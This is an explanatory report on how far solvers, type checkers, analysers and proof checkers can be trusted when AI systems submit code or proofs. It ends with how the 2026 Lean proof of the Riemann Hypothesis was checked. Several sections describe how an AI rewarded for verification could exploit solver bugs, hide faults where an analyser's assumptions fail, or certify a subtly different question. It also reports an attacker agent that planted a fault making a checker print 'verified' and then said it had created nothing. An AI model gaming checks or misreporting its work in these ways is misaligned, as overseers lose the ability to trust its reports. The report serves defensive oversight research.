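One of these bugs involved division by zero. The standard language for SMT solvers lets division by zero have any value, so the equation a ÷ a = 2 has the solution a = 0. Z3 missed a solution of this kind and returned "unsatisfiable".

Later fuzzers have used language models to reach newer parts of the solvers. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) used GPT-4 to turn the solvers' documentation into programs that generate pieces of formulas. Their tool inserted these pieces into formulas that had triggered earlier bugs. About ten million tests led to 45 bug reports on Z3 and cvc5, of which the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. The reports covered 35 crashes, six cases where a solver gave invalid values for a satisfiable formula, and four soundness bugs. Three of the Z3 bugs were more than six years old, though Sun and colleagues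 do not say whether any of these were soundness bugs.

The drop from 184 soundness bugs to four may partly reflect better solvers, since developers had fixed hundreds of bugs in the meantime. But the two projects used different methods, and each of the tools Sun and colleagues compared executed less than half of either solver's lines of code in a day of fuzzing. People are also still finding bugs. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes a six-month campaign that produced 20 bug reports for each of the two solvers, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports wrong answers in both directions from Z3 on finite sets.

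Differential testing cannot find a fault if both solvers give the same wrong answer. Semantic fusion, which Donaldson describes, needs only one solver because the tester builds a formula whose answer is already known. For example, the formulas x > 1 and y < 0 are both satisfiable, with x = 2 and y = −1. The tester combines them, introduces z = x + y, and replaces some occurrences of x with z − y and some occurrences of y with z − x. The result looks quite different, but x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1 still satisfy it, so a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" must be wrong.

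### How often solver bugs reach verifiers

A solver bug can affect verification only if a verifier sends the solver a query that triggers it. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) tested this for Boogie, the intermediate verifier behind Dafny. The tests generated random Boogie programs, ran each according to a separate definition of the language, and compared the result with Boogie's verdict. Boogie rejected some correct programs but never accepted an incorrect one. The paper explains that solver bugs are typically triggered by unusual formulas, which random programs are unlikely to produce, and that Boogie's translation makes the bugs even harder to trigger.

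Donaldson, who has tested verification tools, says he is "not fully sold" on the dangers of bugs in them. His doubt is reasonable when the programs come from people who make honest mistakes, but less so when they come from an AI system rewarded for getting programs verified. That reward encourages the system to look for unlikely faults in a solver, just as it would in a proof kernel.

When a tool wrongly rejects a correct claim, the error can show an author how to get a false claim accepted. Donaldson and his collaborators tested commercial tools that check whether a hardware design computes the same result as a program. Suppose that both compute 4 but the tool wrongly calculates the program's result as 5. It will fail to prove that they match, and its counterexample may reveal the 5. Someone can then submit the false claim that the program computes 5, and the tool may accept it. The developers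 have since fixed the faults found in this testing.

### Rust's type checker

Type checkers verify much less than Dafny does, but they check every program in a language. The type checker in Rust's compiler, for example, is meant to reject programs that could misuse memory, such as by reading it after releasing it. Many organisations choose Rust for this guarantee.

Sim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound*, studied 30 reports that the compiler had accepted programs it should have rejected. They started from 969 reports about types, filtered them by label and read the remaining 320. This left 23 separate soundness issues, to which they added seven from an earlier study. The 30 issues had these consequences:

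| Consequence | Issues |
|---|---|
| The program can misuse memory | 11 |
| The compiler accepts a program but rejects similar ones | 17 |
| A harmless change to a library can stop other programs compiling | 1 |
| The program can behave in a way that misleads programmers | 1 |

Only the 11 issues in the first row violate Rust's main guarantee. Many of the 30 went unnoticed for years, with an average of 1,291 days between the release that introduced an issue and the first report of it. Developers fixed 18 of the issues, on average 324 days after the first report. One of the memory faults, first reported in 2015, still affected the latest version that Sim and colleagues tested. Their selection could have missed other soundness issues, so 30 is not an estimate of the total.

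Most of the issues arose from combinations of language features that each work properly on their own. Earlier fuzzers had found crashes in the Rust compiler but no soundness bugs, because they had no independent way to decide which programs the compiler should reject. Comparing compiler versions did not help much, since most faults were present in many versions. But when Sim and colleagues ran the programs from the 11 memory issues under two tools that detect memory errors at run time, both tools caught all 11.

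### Testing a checker with false claims

Tests that use only valid cases can show that a checker rejects something it should accept, but never that it accepts something false. *Lie to Me* (Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2026) showed how much such tests can miss by testing toolchains for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they ran a program correctly without revealing its private inputs.

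The toolchain translates the program into equations. The person making the proof supplies a value for every variable, and the checker accepts the values if they satisfy the equations. If the toolchain leaves out an equation, honest users notice nothing, because the checker still accepts their values. But a dishonest user can prove a result that the program would never give, which in a financial application could let them withdraw someone else's money.

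Watzinger and colleagues looked for missing equations by running the same program on two inputs and combining the input of one run with the output of the other. For example, one of their programs returns 42 for input 1 and 123 for input 0. Since the program is deterministic, a claim that it returned 123 for input 1 must be false. They mixed the intermediate values from the two runs in different ways so that the false claim broke as few of the other equations as possible.

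This approach found 13 bugs in four toolchains. Five made a toolchain accept false claims, six made it fail on valid ones, and two could do both. In the same testing time, a method that used only valid runs exposed none of the wrong acceptances. The reward for one bug was $70,000. Another bug turned up in only one of ten week-long searches, after 273,132 generated programs. A short test with no failures is therefore weak evidence that a checker is sound, even if the test includes false claims.

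### Analysers that are unsound by choice

A static analyser has to cover every possible run of a program, so it works with approximations. Suppose a program divides by x² − x + 1, where x is a whole number between 0 and 10. An analyser that tracks ranges computes that x² is between 0 and 100 and −x is between −10 and 0, so it puts the divisor between −9 and 101. This range includes 0, so the analyser warns about a possible division by zero. The warning is a false alarm, because the divisor is never less than 1. The range is too wide because the analyser treated x² and −x as if they could vary independently.

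This analyser is sound, because its range always includes every value that can occur. More precise methods would avoid this false alarm, but Rice's theorem implies that no analyser can give the right answer for every program. Designers must therefore choose between raising false alarms and missing some faults.

Many designers of static analysers choose to let them miss some faults. For example, suppose a function takes two records, checks that the second's size is not 0, sets the first's size to 0, and then divides by the second's size. This is safe unless someone passes the same record twice. A sound analyser must consider that case, so it would raise false alarms about many functions whose callers never do this. An analyser can avoid these alarms by assuming that the two records are always different, but it will then miss the fault when they are the same. Other common assumptions are that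 numbers never grow too large for the computer to store and that a loop runs only a few times.

False alarms are a serious problem even in tools that do not promise to find every bug. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) examined 364 warnings from three widely used analysers on the Linux kernel and two other large projects. Two people reviewed each warning, and only 45 were real bugs. The review took about 100 person-hours, more than two for each real bug. People who get about seven false alarms for every real bug would understandably accept an analyser that missed some bugs if it raised fewer false alarms.

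Analysers also miss faults that their designers meant them to catch. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) compared six mature analysers on tens of thousands of programs and found soundness or precision problems in four. *StaAgent* (2025) used language models to write small programs and altered versions of them, then compared the analysers' results on each pair. It found 64 faulty rules in five tools. In *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026), several analysers described as detecting the same memory errors gave different results on the same code, and two reported no bugs.

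Formal proofs about analysers are rare. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found only 19 papers with formal proofs of any kind, eight of which it counts as proving soundness.

Deliberate unsoundness is a sensible compromise for programmers looking for their own mistakes, since every real fault the tool finds helps them. It is much less suitable for overseeing an AI system that may be trying to hide a fault. The system can learn the analyser's assumptions and put the fault where those assumptions don't hold, so a report with no warnings is weak evidence that the code is safe.

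### What determinism does and does not provide

Determinism makes faults easier to repair. If a solver gives the same wrong answer every time, a tester can shorten the formula that causes it, and the developers can reproduce the fault and confirm that their repair works. An AI judge that makes a mistake on one run in ten is much harder to correct. Repeatable faults also helped Sun and colleagues tell known bugs apart. When a newly generated formula triggered a bug, they ran it on different versions of the solver to find the change that had fixed the bug, and they counted bugs with different fixes as different bugs.

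But a deterministic tool can give the same wrong answer for years. Determinism also doesn't guarantee that the tool will give similar results on slightly different inputs. Donaldson explains that renaming a variable or reordering statements can make a verifier fail on a program it had verified, because the solver's search depends on the exact form of its input. Amazon Web Services found that this instability hindered its use of Dafny. *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers* (2018) adds that a failure may mean only that the verifier needs more information, so people cannot tell from the verdict alone whether the program is wrong.

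Instability mostly causes wrong rejections, but it also gives a program's author an excuse to make many small changes until the verifier accepts the program. If the solver is unsound, each change is another chance of a wrong acceptance.

A fault can make a deterministic tool unpredictable. In Vampire, code that handled one special case wrote to a random place in the computer's memory, so the prover gave wrong answers only some of the time. This made the fault very hard to find.

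Repeatable answers also help an author who wants to get a faulty program past the verifier. If the program passes on the author's own copy, it should also pass on the overseer's copy with the same version and settings. The overseer can make this harder by using a different solver that the author did not expect. A better remedy is to require a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer and check it with a much smaller program, so that nobody has to trust the solver's search.

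## Certificates that let an untrusted solver be checked

CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* uses the term "certifying algorithm" for a program that delivers a certificate with each answer. Such a program can be as large and complicated as its developers like, and can even be an AI agent, because a sound checker will reject a certificate for a wrong answer.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1996, Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied this idea to software from untrusted sources. They wanted an operating system to run outsiders' programs inside its kernel, the core that controls the whole computer (and has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant). Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the theory in 1997. The method has four steps:

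1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each.
2. The producer computes a logical statement from the code and the policy. If the statement is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the statement and sends the proof with the code.
4. The recipient computes the statement again from the code it received and checks the proof against it.

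The last step prevents the producer from substituting a statement that is easier to prove. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. A digital signature gives a weaker guarantee. It shows who supplied the code, but as Necula points out, even trusted people and their compilers make mistakes.

The recipient checks the proof once and can then run the code at full speed. The main practical difficulty for Necula and Lee was producing the proofs. Automatic solvers and AI systems can now do much of this work.

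### A certificate worked by hand

The simplest certificates come from SAT (satisfiability) solvers, which handle variables that are either true or false. Their input is a list of clauses, and at least one of the alternatives in each clause must hold. Here are four clauses about two variables:

1. x1 or x2
2. not x1 or x2
3. x1 or not x2
4. not x1 or not x2

No choice of values satisfies all four clauses. The first step in proving this is to show that x2 must be true. If x2 were false, clause 1 would force x1 to be true, but then both alternatives in clause 2 would be false. Because of this conflict, we can add "x2" to the list as clause 5.

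The new clause, clause 5, makes x2 true. Clause 3 then forces x1 to be true, so both alternatives in clause 4 are false. This conflict depends on no assumption, so the clauses contradict each other. A certificate records this by adding the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can never hold.

In the LRAT format, the whole certificate takes two lines:

```
5 2 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only variable 2. A zero ends the clause, and the hints "1 2" list, in order, the clauses that lead to the conflict. The second line adds the empty clause as number 6, with the hints 5, 3 and 4. If the second line omitted hint 5, the checker would reach clause 3 with both variables undecided, could derive nothing from it, and would reject the certificate.

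With two variables, trying all four combinations would be as easy as checking a certificate. A problem with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations, but its certificate may still be short enough to check.

### DRAT and LRAT

Most SAT solvers write certificates in an older format called DRAT, which leaves out the hints. The DRAT version of the example is "2 0" followed by "0". The checker has to find which clauses lead to each conflict, and *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) reports that one step can involve thousands of forced values. This search makes a DRAT checker slower and harder to verify than an LRAT checker, which only follows the hints.

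Both formats let a proof delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves time and cannot create a contradiction. They also let a proof add clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, as long as this cannot make a satisfiable problem unsatisfiable. For example, a proof can introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for "x1 and x2".

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues left solvers unchanged and extended drat-trim, an existing unverified checker, to add the hints. A verified checker then checks the result against the original clauses. Nobody has to trust drat-trim, since a wrong hint can only make the final check fail. The tool could even turn an invalid DRAT proof into a valid LRAT proof, which would do no harm because the LRAT proof would still be correct.

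### What a verified checker adds

The first verified LRAT checkers had proofs about their algorithms, but those proofs did not cover everything in the running programs. *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* (Tan, Heule and Myreen, 2023) lists three gaps: the tool that generates source code, the added code that reads files, and the compiler. The paper's checker, cake_lpr, closes all three with CakeML, the verified compiler behind Candle. Its proof covers everything from reading the file to the machine code, and shows that if cake_lpr reports a formula as unsatisfiable, the formula is unsatisfiable. This guarantee still depends on trusting the proof assistant HOL4, the definition of the problem, and the models of the processor and operating system. The organisers of the main SAT solving competition have used cake_lpr to check solvers' results since 2020.

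Even this guarantee doesn't cover the software that reads the checker's verdict. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) describes a system that ran checkers automatically and looked for the word "VERIFIED" in their output. Because drat-trim prints "NOT VERIFIED" when it rejects a proof, the system counted every check as a success. The developers now test the link between the system and the checker with a satisfiable formula, for which no valid certificate of unsatisfiability can exist. Damaging one line of a good certificate is a less reliable test, because the checker may still be able to complete the proof.

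### Keel

Keel (November 2026) applies proof-carrying code to Linux. Users can load small programs into the Linux kernel, but a static analyser first checks that each one is safe. Like the range analysis in the previous section, the analyser does not keep track of how values are related. Suppose a program writes n bytes into an 800-byte space and then at most 800 − n bytes directly after them. This is always safe, but the analyser treats the starting point and the length of the second write as separate numbers between 0 and 800, concludes that the write could end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

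An earlier project, the eBPF Certificate Framework, let a solver outside the kernel prove that such an overflow cannot happen. For this example, the proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. A checker inside the kernel then decides whether to accept the proof. That checker had about 5,000 lines of C and no proof of correctness, and *Keel* reports 13 bugs in it.

Some rules accepted any conclusion. In the framework's test programs, 7.2% of the proof steps went unchecked. Another rule, about comparing products, is correct for ordinary whole numbers but not for the fixed-size numbers in a computer, where a large product can wrap around and become negative. The researchers found the error when they could not prove the rule in Lean. They used it to build a single 13-step certificate that the old checker accepted as an answer to every question.

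| Measure | Old checker | Keel |
|---|---|---|
| Real program files loaded, out of 1,588 | 1,226 | 1,226 |
| Separate certificates accepted, out of 1,891 | 1,522 | 1,538 |
| Forged certificates | Accepted | Rejected |
| Median time for the largest 1.4% of certificates | 110 microseconds | 55 microseconds |
| Peak memory for the median certificate | 10 KB | 13 KB |

The two checkers gave the same verdict on every real program file, so ordinary use did not reveal the faults. Keel is also faster, mainly because it stores each expression only once and can compare two expressions by their positions in memory.

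Keel has about 6,600 lines of C, and it took about 65,000 lines of proof to connect this code to the Lean version and prove a limit on its running time. Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the proofs, but the researchers do not rely on either model for correctness, because Lean checks every proof. They do rely on the Linux analyser to formulate the question correctly, and Keel cannot detect a mistake there.

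### AI agents that write verified checkers

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, also from November 2026, describes a project that gave AI agents much more of the work. The agents, mostly instances of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every specification, proof and program. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the generated code or proofs.

For most certificate formats, the agents wrote two checkers, one in the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one in Rust. They verified the Rust version with Verus, a program verifier that relies on the solver Z3. To avoid trusting Z3, they modified it to produce certificates and checked all 3,726 answers that Verus had used to verify the three Rust checkers and 17 example programs. Every answer passed, but the agents had designed the certificate format around this code, so the result does not show how many answers would pass for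 other programs.

On large LRAT proofs, the Rust checker was as fast as the unverified checker lrat-trim and about eight times as fast as cake_lpr. The comparison with cake_lpr slightly favours the Rust checker because its guarantee, unlike cake_lpr's, depends on an ordinary compiler being correct.

The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. The project still has to trust this much of its own code:

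| Trusted part | Lines | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 | Yes |
| Copies of the specifications for Verus | 2,538 | Yes |
| Programs that read the input, and related code | 7,308 | No |
| Code that prints the verdicts | 1,150 | No |
| Tools that protect the specifications | 1,357 | No |

The trusted base also includes Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, and the part of Verus that translates programs into logic. A person has to read about 5,000 lines, which is realistic, but must also trust almost 10,000 others that only AI agents and automated tests have examined.

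The human reviewer checks whether each specification matches what people intended. Other agents look for counterexamples, and the project then locks the specification so that the implementing agents cannot weaken it. One specification, which describes the language that Verus uses internally, went through six reviews and failed four. The agents' own tests had all passed every time. But all the agents come from one family of models, so the reviewing agents may miss the same errors as the agents whose work they review.

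The project also planted faults to test its checks. The verified checkers rejected all five false LRAT certificates, and the program that checks Verus's translation stopped all 39 attacks on it. But the surrounding tools, which protect the specifications, tests and printed verdicts, missed 14 of 17 planted faults. One fault made a correct checker print "verified" for a proof it had rejected. An agent playing an attacker produced that fault, then reported that it had created nothing. After repairs, the tools caught all 17, but the agents had written the repairs with those faults in mind.

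### Faults in existing tools

Comparing other programs with the verified checkers and with separate solvers revealed faults in three proof checkers and five solvers:

| Tool | Fault | Status on 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| lrat-check, part of drat-trim | Accepted proofs whose hints led to no conflict | Reported earlier, with a proposed fix |
| drat-trim | Read numbers that start with a zero in base 8, and so checked a different formula | No reply |
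| lrat-trim | Drew a conclusion from a clause that is always true | Corrected in the development version |
| Z3 | Gave wrong answers about finite sets, and about division under unusual settings | All three reports closed, two with a fix |
| clasp | Reported no solution where two existed, and a wrong "best" solution | Fixed |
| Bitwuzla and Boolector | Confused two variables with the same name | Fixed in Bitwuzla; Boolector no longer maintained |
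| Sundance | Proved a different problem from the one in its input | Fix planned |

The first three are the most worrying for oversight, because each of these proof checkers accepted a "proof" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. The verified checkers rejected all of those proofs.

### A valid proof of the wrong problem

Sundance, the small solver from the previous section, failed in a way that no proof checker can detect from the proof alone. An input file for an SMT solver can add an assumption, withdraw it and then request a satisfiability check. Suppose a file adds the assumption x = 1, withdraws it, and then adds x = 2. The remaining problem has a solution, x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and answered "unsatisfiable", with a proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. The project's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, because every step was valid.

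*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* concludes that "a proof certifies the solver's reading of the input." The remedy is for the checker to read the original file itself, as the project's SMT checkers do. They accept a certificate only if every assumption it uses is in force at the point in the file where the query appears.

This makes the solver's reading of the problem irrelevant, but people then have to trust the checker's. The drat-trim fault with leading zeros shows that a checker can misread a problem too. The project had a similar fault. One program confirmed that Verus had translated a question correctly, and another certified the answer, but an unusual symbol could make them read the same text differently. Both reported success on what were in effect two different questions. An AI reviewer found the fault in the fourth review, and the project has since compared how the two programs read two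 million generated inputs and found no disagreement.

The question can also be wrong before it reaches the solver. The version of Verus the project used has three known bugs that let it accept a false claim about an ordinary program. In each case, Verus produces the wrong question, Z3 correctly returns "unsatisfiable", and the project's tools correctly certify that answer. The project's own checkers avoid the constructs that trigger these bugs, but other programs verified with Verus might not.

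A certificate's guarantee can extend back towards the original question. For questions about fixed-size numbers, the project proved in Isabelle that its clauses are unsatisfiable exactly when the original formula is. For most Verus questions, it checks the last stage of each translation separately, but the earlier stages still have to be trusted.

Checking that the certified question is the right one matters most when an AI agent supplies both the question and the answer. The agent could choose a question that is easy to certify but slightly different from the one its overseer cares about. Proof-carrying code guards against this by having the recipient compute the question from the code and the recipient's own policy.

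### Size, time and missing certificates

Certificates can be very large. The 206 LRAT proofs in the zero-trust project's tests took up 21 GB, and the largest was 4.6 GB. Tan and colleagues developed a way to check parts of such a proof on separate computers, and proved that the combined result is still reliable. Keel's certificates are much smaller because each one covers a narrow question about a few variables. The largest that both checkers accepted was 5.6 MB.

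Checking time varies as well. Certifying all 3,726 Verus answers took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as the original verification, but with one of the three checkers it took more than seven times as long. These times are approximate because the laptop was also doing other work. Producing a certificate also slows the solver, by about 16% for clingo, the system that contains clasp.

Cryptography can make a certificate short, but the certificate can be slow to generate and check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, ran the Lean checker nanoda inside a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs. For three simple theorems, the certificates were all about 4 KB, while the exported Lean proofs ranged from 3 to 61 KB. But each certificate took between 15 and 19 minutes to generate, and checking it took at least 100 times as long as checking the Lean proof directly. Such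 certificates are useful for keeping a proof secret, but for small theorems they save no work. People also still have to trust nanoda, since a false proof that nanoda accepts would get a valid certificate.

Some questions have no short certificate in a given format. Counting shows that eleven letters cannot go into ten boxes with at most one letter in each. Resolution, an older kind of proof that repeatedly combines two clauses into one, has no counting step, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the number of boxes. cake_lpr accepts a stronger kind of step, called propagation redundancy, that allows short proofs for this and several similar problems. Tools can convert these proofs into DRAT, but Tan and colleagues note that the converted versions can take significantly longer to check.

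Nobody knows whether any format gives every unsatisfiable formula a certificate whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the formula. Such a format would require the complexity classes NP and coNP to be equal, and most computer scientists expect that they are not. An overseer who accepts only certified answers may therefore have to reject some correct ones. When a certificate is missing, the overseer cannot tell whether the answer is wrong or its proof is too long to write down.

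## How the 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was checked

A small program can check a Lean proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that found it. In November 2026, people accepted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on this basis, although nobody had read the whole proof.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He published a four-page note and a Lean library instead of a paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), which draws on the public log of Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, puts the library at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that both the statement of the theorem and its proof were correct. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the joint statement in full.

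The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to all complex numbers except 1. (A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part.) The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

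### Compiling the library

A Lean project includes files that fix the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib it uses. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that this lets other people compile the code independently. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library. They reported no errors, and all of them reproduced the same exported proof file. ENTER.CO adds that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection matched all of the file's more than 61.5 billion bytes.

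These matching results make it very unlikely that the outcome depended on one faulty or compromised computer. But compiling a Lean project runs its author's code, so a hostile author could interfere with every build in the same way. Successful compilation also doesn't show which theorem the library proves.

### Comparator

To find out which theorem the library proves, the communities wrote a separate file that contains the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. They then used Comparator to compare it with Alpöge's theorem. The nonprofit that develops Lean originally built this tool for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. It needs four inputs:

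| Input | Who supplies it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge file | The overseer | The theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof |
| Solution file | The proof's author | The same theorem with a real proof |
| Theorem names | The overseer | The theorems to compare |
| Permitted axioms | The overseer | Usually Lean's three standard axioms |

Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes how it works:

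1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, which restricts where their code can write.
2. It exports each result to a file that contains only data.
3. It checks that every definition used in the challenge's statement is the same in the solution.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends the solution to Lean's kernel and, if the overseer asks for it, to nanoda as well.

The third step is needed because an author could keep the name "Riemann Hypothesis" but change what it means, for example by redefining the zeta function so that it has only the trivial zeros. The theorem would look the same and be easy to prove, but Comparator would reject it because the definitions differ.

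The guarantee holds only if the overseer can trust the challenge file and everything it imports, the sandbox works, and at least one of the kernels is correct. It also assumes that the overseer has not already compiled the solution, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge file. Anyone who compiled Alpöge's library and then ran Comparator on the same unprotected computer would have broken this last assumption.

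Comparator is also much weaker when the solver has to supply part of the statement. In the documentation's example, a challenge asks whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true or false, and the solver has to fill in an answer and prove that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. A solver could answer "the Riemann Hypothesis", and the proof would be valid because every statement is equivalent to itself. Lean therefore requires another verifier, possibly a person, for such challenges. Alpöge's proof did not raise this problem because Mathlib already contained the whole statement.

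The communities repeated the comparison using con-leche, which has its own comparison function, and both tools found an exact match. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the match covers all five of the library's main theorems. These include a generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help mathematicians study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The theorems do not cover wider families of functions, so not every version of the hypothesis has been proved.

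### Axioms and the exported file

All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Their proofs therefore contain no `sorry`, do not assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and do not rely on compiled calculations like the one behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The checkers then worked on the exported file, which lists definitions, statements and proof terms as data. The joint statement calls this an inert export because the file contains no tactics or other code that could run. A hostile author could still put an invalid proof in it, but could not tamper with the program that reads it. Comparator also avoids Lean's ordinary compiled files where possible, because Lean loads them directly into memory, which the documentation treats as a possible point of attack.

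The checkers examine whatever proof is in the exported file, so nobody has to trust the export program to get the proof right. The program does have to be trusted to export the statement correctly. If it dropped a condition from the definition of the hypothesis, it would do so in both the challenge and the solution, and the two would still match.

### Results from the checkers

| Program | What it checked | Result |
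|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | All 175,187 modules, one at a time | Accepted |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche | Full export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | Full export | Accepted |
| Lean4Lean | All 175,187 modules | Accepted, five of them on a second attempt |

The five modules that Lean4Lean did not accept at first had reached a limit on computing steps, and they passed when Sutherland raised it. Raising the limit is no cause for concern, since allowing more steps does not make a sound checker accept an invalid proof.

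Accounts differ on whether the official kernel had also checked the full export. The joint statement lists it among the programs that had. But according to *Гипотеза Римана*, Sutherland's log shows that his own run of that check was still in progress on 22 November. menow.fr dates the joint statement to 13:55 on 21 November and the log entry to 16:10 UTC the next day, so the communities did not wait for Sutherland's run to finish. Someone else may have completed the check earlier, or the statement may have counted the module-by-module results. The discrepancy is less serious because the official kernel was not the only checker.

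Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated much of the checking. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the modules compiled and passed the official kernel, and that nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. Claude had helped write the proof, and Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, an AI system from the same company. His page could be wrong if Claude Code misreported a result, but he published his scripts and a dated log, and anyone can run the same checks without Claude.

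Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This is nearly right about the proof's validity, but it makes such a failure sound less likely than it is. Four months earlier, the false Collatz disproof had passed both the official kernel and a version of nanoda. The joint statement credits con-leche and con-ron, but not nanoda, with formal soundness proofs relative to set theory, which are stronger evidence.

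A failure would also have been harder to notice than in the Collatz case, because most mathematicians already believed the Riemann Hypothesis.

### Whether Mathlib states the right hypothesis

The checks establish that Alpöge's library proves what Mathlib calls the Riemann Hypothesis. People still had to decide whether Mathlib's version is the one Riemann proposed. It is short enough to read:

```
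def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

This means that for every complex number s, if zeta is zero at s and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition about 1 is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. The true zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib gives it an artificial one, about −0.98. Since this value isn't zero, the condition doesn't change the meaning, but a reader has to know the value isn't zero to be sure.

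The definition of `riemannZeta` is harder to read. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they developed the theory of these functions in Mathlib, including a proof of Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 1, 5, 9, 13 contains infinitely many primes. Mathlib also has proofs that its zeta function is zero at −2, −4 and so on, and that it satisfies the equation relating its values at s and 1 − s. A wrong definition would probably have made some of these known results impossible to prove.

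The paper appeared in July 2025, 16 months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adjusted the formal statement to suit his proof. The joint statement says that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, published several days later, is therefore wrong to suggest that nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported confirming it.

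Sutherland also checked whether other statements equivalent to the hypothesis could be derived from Alpöge's proof. This is a useful test because some equivalents are much easier to read. For example, Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when every whole number n from 1 upwards satisfies

σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × log H

Here σ(n) is the sum of n's divisors, H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and log is the natural logarithm. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.3. A reader can understand this inequality without knowing about complex numbers.

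Few tasks in AI oversight would offer such favourable conditions for checking. The statement was short and famous, specialists had formalised it in advance, and the announcement drew enough attention that dozens of people spent time and computing power checking the proof.

### Certification and understanding

Alpöge does not fully understand the proof. Mint (2026) quotes him as saying that he was releasing it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He chose the general approach but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. According to the note, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof adapts Stepanov's earlier argument for a simpler version of the problem. That argument depends on counting a zero several times, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Ideas from a simplified setting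 led Alpöge and Claude to try instead a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested the length of the chain, √X for a sum over numbers up to X. In a footnote, Alpöge warned that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

The state of the Lean code makes the proof harder to read. Alpöge said that an attempt at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, and several outlets reported the figure as fact. Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that he later called the number a joke but admitted that the code contains a lot of garbage. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expects that mathematicians working together could reduce the proof to fewer than 10,000 pages, and possibly fewer than 1,000.

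Rubinstein has begun a readable account with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann Hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces this bound to 13 further hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so a mathematician could not accept the result from the draft alone. The Lean proof has no such gaps, but it is far too long for anyone to follow.

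The draft is still useful as evidence about the formal proof. It includes a worked example and a survey of the published results that the Lean library relies on. A proof that exploited a bug in a checker would need only a few lines and no number theory, so the recognisable mathematics throughout the argument makes an exploit less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

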